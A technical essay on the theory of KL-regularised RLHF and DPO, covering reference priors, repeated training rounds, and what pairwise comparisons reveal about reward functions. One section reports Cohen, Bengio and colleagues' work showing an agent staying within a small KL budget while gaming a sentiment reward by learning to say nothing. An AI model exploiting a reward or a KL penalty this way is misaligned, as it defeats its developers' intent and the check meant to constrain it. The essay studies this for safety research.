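MARA uses as its anchor a good response that is likely under the reference, and raises the rewards of less likely good responses until this condition holds. In the example, the rare method needs a bonus of β log 99, which is 0.46. At β = 0.001 it would need only 0.0046, so a small change to the reward can greatly affect diversity.

In tests on language models, with and without verifiable rewards, and on a chemical language model that designs molecules, MARA improved diversity without reducing quality, and it needed no separate measure of diversity. Its bonus cancels π_ref among the good responses, so this result is evidence that developers sometimes want something other than the posterior. Cancelling π_ref also makes the definition of "good" more important. If a correct proof followed by a paragraph of nonsense counts as good, MARA makes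 it as likely as the same proof without the nonsense.

Reversing the penalty doesn't automatically help. With a penalty on KL(π_ref || π), setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y))

where the constant λ makes the probabilities sum to one. In the three-response example this gives C a probability of 0.44 at β = 1 and 0.94 at β = 0.1. The concentration is milder than the exponential tilt's, but the policy still ends up favouring one response heavily. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that the gradient of this objective isn't the gradient of a mass-covering divergence, so the usual intuition doesn't carry over.

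*Beyond Mode Collapse* agrees that GRPO's KL term doesn't stop a policy from settling on one kind of high-reward answer, but attributes this to the mode-seeking direction of the divergence between policy and target. The two explanations can both be right. The reward, reference and penalty determine which policy is optimal, while the divergence minimised in training determines how a network approximates that policy when it can't represent it exactly. A mass-covering divergence would help with the approximation but would leave the 99-to-1 ratio in the table unchanged.

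### How trustworthy is the prior?

Korbak's defence of the prior assumes that text similar to the reference model's is reasonably safe. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that a policy can be close to a model of trustworthy people without being close to the people themselves.

Training a model to imitate people keeps KL(people || model) small, but that doesn't bound KL(policy || people). Suppose the people never take a certain harmful action, but the model gives it a probability of one in 1,000 because the training data is too limited to rule it out. A policy that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the people. A policy that always takes the harmful action has a divergence from the model of only ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats.

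Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator. It considers every computable hypothesis about how the people behave, starts with more belief in hypotheses that correspond to shorter programs, and updates on what the people do. The proof has four steps:

1. Take any hypothesis about the people's behaviour, and an event that has never happened before.
2. Construct a second hypothesis that makes the same predictions until the event happens, and then predicts that the people will pursue a high reward.
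3. If the extra instructions take Δ bits, the second hypothesis starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the belief in the first. The data can't change this ratio before the event, because both hypotheses make the same predictions.
4. Once the event happens, a policy can pursue the high reward at a total divergence of at most Δ bits, however long it continues.

If Δ is 20, the KL divergence is at most 13.9 nats over the agent's lifetime. The instructions can be short because "maximise this sum of rewards" is a simple rule, and the event can be simple too. More training data helps very little, since new kinds of events keep happening. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

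The researchers looked for a similar effect in a real model. Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, played a student, and an agent based on the same model played a teacher. After each student reply, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive the reply sounded. A fixed penalty per token didn't work well because the agent either ignored it after finding a high-reward strategy or never learned anything. The researchers therefore built a hard limit of 10 or 20 nats per conversation into the policy.

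With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student tended to do the same, and the sentiment classifier gave empty replies a neutral score of 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit more of these exchanges into the 256-token limit. Most of the divergence came in the first few replies, because once a transcript contains several silences, the original model also predicts more silence. With 10 nats, the agent did this only part of the time. GPT-3.5, acting as a judge, preferred the original model's conversations to the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time and to the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time.

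A budget of 10 nats is enough to make a one-in-22,000 event certain. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations in the training data has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of the model but moved more than 10 nats from the human text. Making the conversations longer with the same total budget didn't weaken the effect, and with 20 nats the longer conversations contained a larger share of empty replies. Behaviour can therefore change a lot even when the average divergence per token is low.

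The experiment confirms that a policy can redirect a model towards simple, unhuman behaviour while incurring only a small KL penalty. It doesn't confirm the theorem's claim that high-reward strategies are simple because they are optimal, since silence is simple whether or not it is optimal. The reward was also crude, and Mixtral isn't an ideal Bayesian. But the experiment directly challenges the idea that the prior will compensate for a bad reward.

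Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis about the people it imitates gives it. If three such hypotheses give an action probabilities of 0, 0.01 and 0.02, the imitator gives it 0, while an equally weighted average would give it 0.01. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the imitator asks a person for help with the remaining probability. If one of the plausible hypotheses describes the people correctly, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than they do, so any policy within a given KL budget of the imitator is also within that budget of the people. Nobody yet has a practical way to compute this imitator for a large model, and a policy that stays close to people may also be less capable than one that doesn't.

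A prior can also be too narrow. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) studies control problems in which the reference is a normal distribution over actions. The paper fixes the reference's mean at a level that achieves 60% of optimal performance and varies its spread. As the spread approached zero, the KL term and the gradients exploded, and learning slowed or failed. This happens because a difference d between the policy's mean and the reference's contributes d²/(2s²) nats to the KL, where s is the reference's standard deviation. A difference of 1 adds 0.5 nats when s is 1 and 50 nats when s is 0.1. So a useful reference has to be uncertain enough to permit improvement, but Cohen and colleagues' agent exploits that same uncertainty.

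### What developers do with the penalty

Practitioners use different references and penalty strengths. Lambert reports that the reference is most often the instruction-tuned model, but can also be a checkpoint from earlier reinforcement learning. The Kimi method resets the reference every round, and A*-PO makes the penalty very small. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* describes a run in which GRPO trained the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model directly on verifiable rewards with no penalty. Over about a million episodes, the reward increased while the divergence from the reference rose and then fluctuated, a pattern the lecture calls healthy.

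The success of such runs fits the critic's instrumental view better than the Bayesian one. A program that checks answers doesn't become less accurate as the policy changes, so one of the main reasons for slowing that change disappears. With β = 0 the objective contains no prior, and the reference influences the result only as the starting point for a limited amount of training.

Even the original controller for β is hard to interpret as Bayesian updating, because the weight on the "evidence" depended on how far the policy had already moved, not on how informative the reward was. According to the same lecture, the controller changed β at each step by a tenth of the relative gap between the actual and target divergence. That gap was capped at 20%, so β could rise or fall by at most 2% per step.

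### A reference that moves

Another critic in the forum discussion suggested that a well-tuned PPO could work without the explicit KL penalty, because PPO already limits how far the policy moves in each update. Korbak found this plausible and replied that clipping and early stopping act as implicit KL penalties and can still be seen as updating a prior.

We can check this in an idealised case. Suppose that each round of training fully maximises

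E_π[r] − α KL(π || πₜ)

where πₜ is the policy at the start of the round. The first round gives a distribution proportional to π_ref exp(r/α), the second multiplies this by exp(r/α) again, and after k rounds the policy is proportional to

π_ref(y) exp(k r(y)/α)

This is the tilted distribution at temperature α/k, so Korbak is right that the result still has the form of a posterior. But its temperature depends on how long training lasts. If α = 10, the temperature is 1 after ten rounds and 0.1 after a hundred. With enough rounds, the policy collapses onto the highest-reward responses.

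(This may help explain a regularity that Korbak and colleagues say their perspective doesn't account for. Bai and colleagues found in 2022 that average reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training. If rewards under the reference are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a tilted distribution that is D nats from the reference gains exactly σ√(2D) in average reward. A run that passes through tilted distributions of falling temperature would therefore follow such a curve.)

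Adding a second penalty, β KL(π || π_ref), removes the dependence on training time. If c is the factor that multiplies the reward in the exponent, each round changes c to (1 + αc)/(α + β). With α = β = 1, c goes from 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, and approaches 1, which gives the ordinary tilted distribution at β = 1. The local penalty affects only how fast c converges. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) uses two penalties of this kind. In its experiments, reversing the local one to KL(πₜ || π) made the learning curves more stable but consistently lowered final performance.

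Resetting the reference between rounds of training has the same cumulative effect as using only the local penalty. In the three-response example, two rounds at β = 1 give:

| Stage | A | B | C | KL from the original reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reference | 0.700 | 0.250 | 0.050 | 0 |
| After round 1 | 0.400 | 0.389 | 0.211 | 0.252 |
| After round 2 | 0.133 | 0.350 | 0.517 | 1.106 |

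The last row is the tilted distribution for a single round at β = 0.5. In Bayesian terms, the second round uses the first posterior as its prior and updates on the same evidence again. A new reward model doesn't avoid this if it estimates the same preferences, because it gives roughly the same rewards and the exponent still doubles. But if the second round rewards a different property, such as brevity when the first rewarded accuracy, adding the two rewards may be what the developer wants.

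A developer who plans k rounds with the same reward can use kβ in each round to end at temperature β. It also helps to measure divergence from the original reference, because the divergences of the separate rounds don't add up to the total. The second round moves the policy 0.280 nats from its position after the first, so adding the two rounds' divergences gives 0.532 nats, less than half the true total of 1.106.

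## How much of a reward function can comparisons reveal?

Even unlimited comparisons can't reveal a reward function completely. Suppose a developer can repeat every comparison indefinitely, and so knows exactly how often people prefer one response to another. If two different reward functions both reproduce all these frequencies, they both fit the data perfectly, and more comparisons can't distinguish them.

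### What Bradley–Terry comparisons determine

Fix a prompt, draw each response as a point, and join two points if people have compared those responses. Assume that this graph is connected, so that a path of joins leads from any response to any other. Assume also that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model with finite rewards. If p is the frequency with which people prefer y₁ to y₂, inverting the logistic function gives

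r(y₁) − r(y₂) = log [p/(1 − p)]

for every joined pair. Now suppose that another reward function r′ also fits. It must have the same gaps, so for every joined pair

r′(y₁) − r(y₁) = r′(y₂) − r(y₂)

The difference r′(x,y) − r(x,y) is therefore the same at both ends of every edge. Since the graph is connected, the difference is the same for every response to the prompt. It can vary from prompt to prompt, so r′(x,y) = r(x,y) + f(x). Conversely, adding any f(x) to the reward leaves the reward gap between any two responses to the same prompt unchanged, so the new reward fits equally well. These comparisons therefore determine the reward up to a shift that depends only on the prompt.

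In the three-response example, where A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, people prefer B to A 73.1% of the time and C to B 73.1% of the time. Each frequency implies a reward gap of 1, so we can infer that C's reward is 2 higher than A's without anyone comparing the two directly.

The proof works for any strictly increasing link function (the formula that turns a reward gap into a choice probability), provided the developer knows it. Assuming the wrong link gives the wrong gaps, but the developer can sometimes detect the error from the data. For example, the same two frequencies imply that people prefer C to A 88.1% of the time if the link comes from the logistic distribution, but 89.1% if it comes from the normal distribution.

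With limited data, errors in the estimated reward gaps accumulate along a path of compared pairs. If each estimated gap has an independent standard error of 0.1, the gap between two responses 25 pairs apart has a standard error of 0.5. Preference datasets often contain only two responses per prompt, so most of the links between responses come from the reward model's weights, which are shared across prompts. If a model scores responses on length and politeness, but both responses in every compared pair have the same length, the data don't constrain the weight on length.

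*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proposes a measure of connectivity, defined as the lowest value of a ratio for any two candidate reward functions. Each function assigns a reward gap to a compared pair, which is the difference in reward between its two responses. The numerator is the average squared difference between the two functions' gaps on the compared pairs. The denominator is the variance of the difference between the two functions on the responses of interest, calculated within each prompt. When connectivity is close to zero, two reward models can agree on nearly all the training comparisons and still disagree about the responses of interest.

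They trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested all of them on comparisons from UltraFeedback, one of the four.

| Training data | Average reward gap | Connectivity to test data (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

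HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF emphasise safety, while UltraFeedback covers general instructions, which may explain why the first two have low connectivity to UltraFeedback. Connectivity doesn't fully predict accuracy, since PKU-SafeRLHF gave slightly higher accuracy than HH-RLHF with about a quarter of the connectivity.

### Responses that nobody compared

If the graph splits into separate groups, the proof applies within each group but not between groups, so each group has its own free constant. Suppose people compare two English replies with each other and two French replies with each other, but never compare across languages. If we add 3 to both French rewards, the new rewards fit the data equally well. If all four replies have equal rewards and equal probabilities under the reference policy, this change raises the French replies' share of the tilted distribution from 50% to 95% at β = 1. Comparing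 just one English reply with one French reply enough times would remove the ambiguity.

The prompt-only shift has the same cause. People normally compare responses to the same prompt, so each prompt is a separate group with its own constant.

### People who never make mistakes

If people always choose the response with the higher reward, every choice frequency is 0 or 1, and the comparisons reveal only the order of the rewards. Rewards of 0, 1 and 4 then fit the choices as well as 0, 1 and 2, although the two sets give different tilted distributions. Inconsistent choices are more informative, because how often people choose the worse response shows how close the two rewards are.

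Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to perfectly consistent choices doesn't give meaningful reward gaps either. The loss on a correctly ranked pair keeps falling as the gap grows, from 0.313 at a gap of 1 to 0.007 at a gap of 5, so the final gaps depend on when training stops. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes a variant of DPO called identity preference optimisation, which keeps the gaps from growing indefinitely by fitting each one to a fixed target. Their size then depends on that target rather than on how strong anyone's preference is.

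### An unknown amount of noise

The Bradley–Terry formula also assumes a particular amount of noise. A more general version is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ([r(y₁) − r(y₂)]/c)

where c is larger for less consistent labellers. The data determine only r/c, so doubling both the rewards and c changes nothing. Setting c to 1, as the standard formula does, amounts to measuring rewards in units of labeller noise.

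Tuning β can correct for this only if c is the same everywhere. Suppose c is 0.5 for cooking questions and 2 for medical ones, because medical answers are harder to judge. A true reward gap of 1 then produces 88% agreement on cooking and 62% on medicine, so the standard model fits gaps of 2 and 0.5. At β = 0.5, the tilt multiplies the better answer's odds by 55 for a cooking question but by only 2.7 for a medical one.

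One response may also be harder to judge than another. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study a model in which people's perceptions of a response's quality follow a normal distribution with mean r(y) and standard deviation w(y). The probability of preferring y₁ is

N([r(y₁) − r(y₂)] / √[w(y₁)² + w(y₂)²])

where N(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. A Bradley–Terry model can represent disagreement about two responses only by shrinking the gap between their rewards, whereas this model can also increase their spreads.

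Giving each response its own spread as well as a mean makes the ambiguity worse. Fang and colleagues show that adding a constant to every mean, or multiplying every mean and spread by the same positive number, leaves all the preference probabilities unchanged. With only a few responses, the probabilities leave even more undetermined. For example, three responses have three means and three spreads. Fixing the constant and the multiplier leaves four unknowns, but there are only three preference probabilities to determine them.

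Their solution is to ask two further questions about each response on its own, such as whether it is at least acceptable and whether it is good. Each answer shows whether the perceived quality reaches a threshold, t₁ or t₂. If a response passes them with probabilities q₁ and q₂, and z₁ and z₂ are the values at which N gives those probabilities, then

w = (t₂ − t₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and r = t₁ + w z₁

Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If a response is rated acceptable in 84% of judgements and good in 50%, z₁ is 1 and z₂ is 0, so its mean and spread are both 1. If another response is rated acceptable in only 69% of judgements and good in 50%, its mean is also 1 but its spread is 2.

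With exact probabilities, these two anchors determine both numbers for every response, even without comparisons. They also remove the prompt-only shift, provided that "acceptable" means the same thing on every prompt. The developer still chooses the numbers 0 and 1, which set the units. Existing preference datasets often lack anchor labels, so in their experiments Fang and colleagues got them from other reward models or from language models acting as judges. Their method consistently did better than the alternatives on four datasets with divided preferences, but the scale it learned came partly from the models that supplied the labels.

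A fitted spread may also reflect something other than labelling error. People may disagree when a task is vague or when their preferences really differ, so *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which also fits a scale, does not claim to recover annotation noise.

### When the Bradley–Terry model is wrong

Real preferences may not fit any set of rewards. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model the log-odds around such a cycle must add up to zero, but here they add up to 2.54.

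Pukdee and colleagues give an exact condition for a fit. Let P(y,y′) be the probability that a randomly drawn comparison has y as the winner and y′ as the loser. The preferences fit a Bradley–Terry model if and only if some positive function h satisfies

P(y,y′)/P(y′,y) = h(y)/h(y′)

for every compared pair, in which case the reward is log h plus a constant. This always holds if the dataset's winners and losers come from independent draws, with probabilities p₊(y) and p₋(y). The reward is then log [p₊(y)/p₋(y)].

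Developers can arrange this by having one model write all the winners and another write all the losers. The resulting reward measures how much more likely the winners' model is than the losers' model to write a given response, so it may reward the winners' model's verbal habits along with its better answers. If someone creates each winner by editing the loser, the two are no longer independent, and Pukdee and colleagues warn that the preference model may be wrong. It can still be right, because dependent pairs can have the same preference probabilities as independent ones.

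When no rewards fit exactly, training finds the closest Bradley–Terry model. Pukdee and colleagues prove that it minimises the average KL divergence from the true preference probabilities to the model's, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. The learned reward therefore depends on which pairs the developer collects. For the 70% cycle, the best fits are:

| Share of comparisons (A–B, B–C, C–A) | Fitted rewards of A, B, C | Predicted preference for A over C | True preference for A over C |
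|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 0, 0, 0 | 50% | 30% |
| 45%, 45%, 10% | 0.89, 0.44, 0 | 71% | 30% |
| 50%, 50%, none | 1.69, 0.85, 0 | 84% | 30% |

In the second row, the developer has unlimited data on A against C, and the model still gets that comparison the wrong way round.

Stable learned rewards are not evidence that a Bradley–Terry model fits the preferences. In a simulation, Pukdee and colleagues changed the preferences so that no such model fitted them exactly, while keeping the closest one the same. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the learned rewards approached the closest model's rewards just as they had before the change. But the average error in the predicted probabilities fell only from 10 to 7 percentage points, whereas before the change it had fallen from 7 to 3.

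### People with different preferences

A single reward function may fail to fit because different people have different rewards. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, ask whether a developer could discover the mix of preferences in a population if each person makes one anonymous comparison. (Raheja and Pochhi cite this paper for the result but give its author as "Qin et al.")

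The answer is no, and the proof takes two lines. Suppose that half the population has some set of preferences and the other half has exactly the opposite, so that every reward gap is z for one half and −z for the other. The overall frequency is then

½σ(z) + ½σ(−z) = ½

for every pair, whatever z is. A population split between passionate opponents produces the same data as one in which nobody cares.

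Choices among three responses can distinguish a population with opposing preferences from an indifferent one. Suppose that a short, a medium and a long answer have rewards of −2, 0 and 2 for people who like long answers, and 2, 0 and −2 for people who like short ones. With equal numbers of each group, every pairwise comparison splits 50–50. If people choose among all three answers according to the natural extension of the Bradley–Terry model, they pick the medium one only 12% of the time. If everyone were indifferent, they would pick it a third of the time.

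Chidambaram and colleagues restate a general theorem, proved by Fox and colleagues in 2012, that one choice per person among three or more options is enough to identify the whole distribution of preferences. The theorem assumes that each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features, that those features vary enough, that very strong preferences are rare enough, and that the options people see don't depend on their preferences.

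Collecting many comparisons from each person also works, but it takes at least as many different comparisons as there are features, which could be thousands. Strictly, each person would also have to repeat every comparison many times, because the calculation uses their exact choice probabilities.

In one experiment, Chidambaram and colleagues simulated three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and collected one choice from each simulated user. Their algorithm sorted users into types and trained a separate policy for each type. For the opposite personalities, the best policy predicted preferences correctly 52% and 55% of the time when users chose between two options, and 58% for both when they chose among three. For the third personality, accuracy fell from 65% with two options to 63% with three. Training on the true personality labels gave 71% to 77%, so the types weren't easy to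 find even though they were identifiable in principle.

Pairs can suffice under stronger assumptions. In a toy example in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023), a model built for exactly two annotators recovered both annotators' preferences from unlabelled pairs. This is consistent with the impossibility proof, which shows only that pairs can't separate every possible mix.

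Pairwise comparisons also don't reveal the population's average reward. Suppose 60% of people give A a reward 2 points higher than B, and 40% give it a reward 4 points lower. The average gap is −0.4, in favour of B, but people choose A 53.6% of the time, so a single Bradley–Terry model fits a gap of +0.14, in favour of A. If the minority's dislike doubles to 8 points, the average gap falls to −2.0, but people still choose A 52.9% of the time. *The Sign Estimator* describes this distortion as giving too little influence to strong preferences and too much to weak ones. According to *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), DPO in effect follows the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often people prefer it to the others.

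Disagreement has other possible causes. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, consider an even split on one pair. It may come from two camps with firm, opposite views, from people who each answer inconsistently, or from people who see a tie but have to pick one. If each forced choice is a fair coin flip, these cases look the same in anonymous answers.

Letting people abstain on the questionnaire would reveal ties. Asking each person the same question twice would reveal lasting disagreement, because people with stable, opposing preferences disagree with each other more often than they change their own judgements. In the example with long and short answers, two random people disagree about the short and medium answers 50% of the time, but one person's two judgements differ only 21% of the time. This assumes that the second judgement is fresh, which it won't be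 if people remember the first.

### Rewards earned over several steps

An agent that uses tools or moves through an environment may earn a reward at every step. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, provide a framework for deciding whether the data reveal enough about such a reward. They treat a data source as a function f that takes a reward function R and returns the data that R would produce in unlimited quantity. They treat the intended use as another function g, which takes R and returns, for example, the best policy. The data are sufficient if, for any two reward functions,

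f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

Comparisons are sufficient for a given use if all reward functions that fit them give the same result in that use. Bradley–Terry comparisons are enough to compute the tilted distribution on the same prompts, because the reward functions that fit them differ only by a shift that depends on the prompt, which doesn't change the distribution. Noiseless comparisons reveal only how responses rank, which is enough to find the best response but not to compute the tilted distribution.

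With several steps, there is a new ambiguity called potential shaping. Let s be the current state, a the action, s′ the next state, and γ the discount factor, a number below 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. Choose any function Φ of the state that is zero at the end of the task, and define

R₂(s,a,s′) = R₁(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

When we add up the discounted rewards along a trajectory, each Φ cancels except the one at the start, so the total changes by −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the initial state.

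For example, an agent gets a reward of 0 for writing a draft and 10 for finishing it. With γ = 0.9, the total is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. If Φ is 5 for the draft and 0 for the other states, the rewards become 4.5 and 5, and the total is still 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9. Someone who judges only completed tasks therefore cannot tell how much of the credit belongs to the draft.

Skalse and colleagues prove what different kinds of comparison leave undetermined about a reward function, assuming unlimited data. A fragment is any part of a trajectory, and noisy choices follow a Bradley–Terry model with a known noise level.

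| What people compare | Undetermined with noisy choices | Undetermined with noiseless choices |
|---|---|---|
| Any fragments | Rewards for impossible transitions | At least those rewards and the scale |
| Complete trajectories | Potential shaping with the same Φ at every initial state, and rewards for unreachable transitions | At least those and the scale |
| Lotteries over complete trajectories | – | Exactly those and the scale |

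Comparisons between fragments reveal the most because they can include comparing a single step with an empty fragment, whose total reward is zero, though it is hard to imagine asking a person to do this. If the choices are noiseless, the remaining ambiguity depends on the environment. In the worst case, any change to the rewards that preserves their order and keeps zero at zero leaves the choices the same.

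Skalse and colleagues let people compare trajectories with different starting points, so the potential Φ must have the same value at every initial state. RLHF labellers usually compare only responses to the same prompt, so Φ can differ between prompts, and the reward can again shift by an amount that depends only on the prompt.

Comparisons between lotteries can reveal the relative sizes of reward gaps even when people's choices aren't noisy. If B's reward is halfway between A's and C's, a rational person is indifferent between B for certain and an even chance of A or C. If the rewards of A, B and C are 0, 1 and 4, the person is indifferent when the chance of C is one in four. This method assumes that people reason correctly about expected values, which is at least as strong an assumption as the Bradley–Terry model.

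### Learning from behaviour instead

Economists faced a similar problem when they tried to infer people's preferences from their decisions over time. In a dynamic discrete choice model, each action has a long-run value, and the person adds a random Gumbel-distributed shock to each value and picks the action with the highest total. Machine-learning researchers often assume instead that the agent randomises on purpose because it receives a bonus for the entropy of its policy. This bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform reference, apart from a constant. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that the two models produce identical behaviour when their scales match.

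They therefore share the same ambiguity, which Magnac and Thesmar established for the economic model in 2002. Two reward functions produce the same behaviour if and only if they differ by

γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

for some function Φ, where the expectation is over the next state. The reason is that adding the same amount to the long-run value of every action in a state doesn't affect the choice between them. In a one-step problem there is no next state, and what remains is a shift that depends only on the current state, just like the prompt-only shift.

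In *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) point out that the log-probability of each action is one of the rewards that explain the behaviour. They set the temperature to 1 because behaviour doesn't reveal the temperature and the scale of the reward separately.

Economists remedy this with an anchor action whose reward they already know in every state. In Rust's 1987 model of bus maintenance, the anchor is replacing the engine. If its reward is known, the observed choices and the environment's dynamics determine all the other rewards. Setting an unknown reward to zero also gives a unique answer, but the zero is a convention, so the answer may not match what the person wants.

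### When the ambiguity matters

Adding a term to the reward that depends only on the prompt does not change the optimal policy. It also does not affect a comparison of two policies on the same prompts, since it changes both average rewards equally. Van der Laan and colleagues prove the corresponding result for behaviour over several steps, showing that data that do not determine the reward still determine the difference between two policies' values.

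Skalse and colleagues find that most data sources are good enough for computing an optimal policy in the same environment. Noiseless comparisons are an exception when outcomes are random. Suppose an agent can get B for certain or gamble on a 40% chance of C and a 60% chance of A. If A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the gamble is worth 0.8 and B is better. If C's reward is 4 instead, the gamble is worth 1.6 and is better than B. Both sets of rewards rank the three outcomes in the same order, so noiseless comparisons of the outcomes can't determine which option is better.

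Even with perfect Bradley–Terry data, learned rewards can't be reliably compared across prompts. If a reward model gives a chatbot's cooking answers an average of 3 and its legal answers an average of 1, the difference may reflect only the arbitrary constant in each prompt's rewards. A developer who uses these averages to decide which topic needs work could easily choose the wrong one.

Absolute thresholds fail for the same reason. Suppose a system sends a question to a human expert whenever its best response has a reward below zero. Adding 5 to every reward for a prompt doesn't change how well the rewards fit the comparisons, but it may stop the system from asking for help. Using the threshold amounts to comparing each response with asking an expert, an option that labellers never saw. Including "ask an expert" among the responses that people compare would show how its reward compares with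 theirs. Two anchors like those of Fang and colleagues would also work.

Adding a second reward of known scale to a learned reward is safe if the learned reward is ambiguous only up to a shift that depends on the prompt, but an unknown noise level can reverse which answer scores higher. Suppose a long answer is 1 point better than a short one before a penalty of 1.5 points for its extra length. The short answer should then score half a point higher. If the labellers' noise scale c is 0.5 but the reward model is fitted with a scale of 1, the learned gap is 2, and the long answer scores half a point higher. Tuning β afterwards can't fix this, because β rescales the total reward without changing the relative weight of its two parts.

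Moving to an environment with different dynamics can be worse still. Suppose a submitted report is accepted half the time and otherwise rejected, and a reward inferred from behaviour implies that submitting is worth 0 on average. Rewards of 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection fit this average, but so do −1 and 1, or 100 and −100. If the chance of acceptance rises to 90%, submitting is worth 0.8, −0.8 or 80 respectively. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the reward may depend on the outcome, rewards inferred this way can give an action any expected value wherever the dynamics change.

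Rewards inferred from comparisons of complete trajectories transfer better, because people can compare an accepted report directly with a rejected one. The remaining ambiguity from potential shaping doesn't change the optimal policies under any dynamics with the same discount factor. But the data don't constrain the rewards for transitions that were unreachable in the original environment, some of which may be common in a new one.

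## Does the reward implied by a trained policy match the reward behind the preferences?

Under ideal conditions, the reward implied by a DPO-trained policy matches the reward behind people's choices, apart from a shift that depends only on the prompt. This implicit reward is β log [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], which can be computed from the policy and its reference. The two rewards give the same gaps between responses to a prompt if the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, unlimited comparisons link all the responses, and the policy can represent the tilted distribution. Real training never fully meets these conditions, and the mismatch can be large enough to reverse the order of two responses.

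### One member of each family

Comparisons can't distinguish r(x,y) from r(x,y) + f(x), so rewards form families whose members differ only by a function of the prompt. The main theorem of Rafailov and colleagues is that every family has a member of the form β log(π/π_ref) for some policy π, as long as β is positive and the reference gives every response nonzero probability. Because β log Z(x) depends only on the prompt, subtracting it from any reward r in the family gives another member, which equals β log(π*/π_ref).

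They also prove that there is only one such member. Suppose that r and r + f both have this form, with policies π and π′. Then

π′(y|x) = π(y|x) exp(f(x)/β)

Both policies' probabilities sum to 1, so summing over responses gives exp(f(x)/β) = 1, and therefore f(x) = 0. The unique member is the reward whose partition function is 1.

In the three-response example at β = 1, the implicit rewards are −0.559, 0.441 and 1.441, as found earlier. An implicit reward of zero means that the response is exactly as likely under the policy as under the reference, which has little to do with its quality. The average implicit reward of a policy's own outputs is β KL(π || π_ref), or 0.252 here. This average grows whenever the policy drifts further from the reference, even if the responses are getting worse.

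### The same policy with another reference

Someone who downloads a trained model may not know which reference or β the developer used. The table shows three ways to calculate implicit rewards from the same policy (0.400, 0.389, 0.211).

| Reference used for the reading | β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) | 1 | −0.559 | 0.441 | 1.441 |
| Original | 0.5 | −0.280 | 0.220 | 0.720 |
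| Uniform | 1 | 0.183 | 0.153 | −0.456 |

Using the wrong β changes the scale of the implied rewards but keeps their order, while using the wrong reference reverses the order because the policy's raw probabilities still reflect how common each response was before training. Even the developer's reference may be a substitute. When the model that wrote the compared responses isn't available, Rafailov and colleagues recommend training a reference on the preferred responses.

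A policy identical to its reference has an implicit reward of zero for every response, which implies that people choose between any two responses at random. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) base a criticism of DPO on this in *Explicit Preference Optimization*. They consider a reference that is already ideal on some prompts and poor on others, and prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, no loss in a broad class that includes DPO can improve the policy on the poor prompts without making it worse on the ideal ones.

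For example, suppose the reference already answers B 73.1% of the time and A 26.9% of the time, which matches how often people prefer each. At β = 1, DPO raises B to 88.1%. Exact maximisation of the KL-regularised objective with the true reward would do the same, so the fault, if it is one, is in the objective and not in DPO's way of recovering the reward.

### Responses missing from the data

Now suppose that people compare only A and B. They prefer B 73.1% of the time, so the DPO loss fixes the implicit gap between them at 1, which at β = 1 means

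π(B)/π(A) = (0.25/0.70) × e = 0.971

Nothing in the loss depends on C. All the policies below have exactly the same loss.

| π(A) | π(B) | π(C) | Implicit rewards of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.507 | 0.492 | 0.001 | −0.323, 0.677, −3.912 |
| 0.482 | 0.468 | 0.050 | −0.373, 0.627, 0 |
| 0.400 | 0.389 | 0.211 | −0.559, 0.441, 1.441 |
| 0.051 | 0.049 | 0.900 | −2.624, −1.624, 2.890 |

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) proves the general version. If a policy minimises the DPO loss, we can multiply the probabilities of all the responses in the data by a common factor and distribute the remaining probability among the other responses in any way, and the new policy will also minimise the loss.

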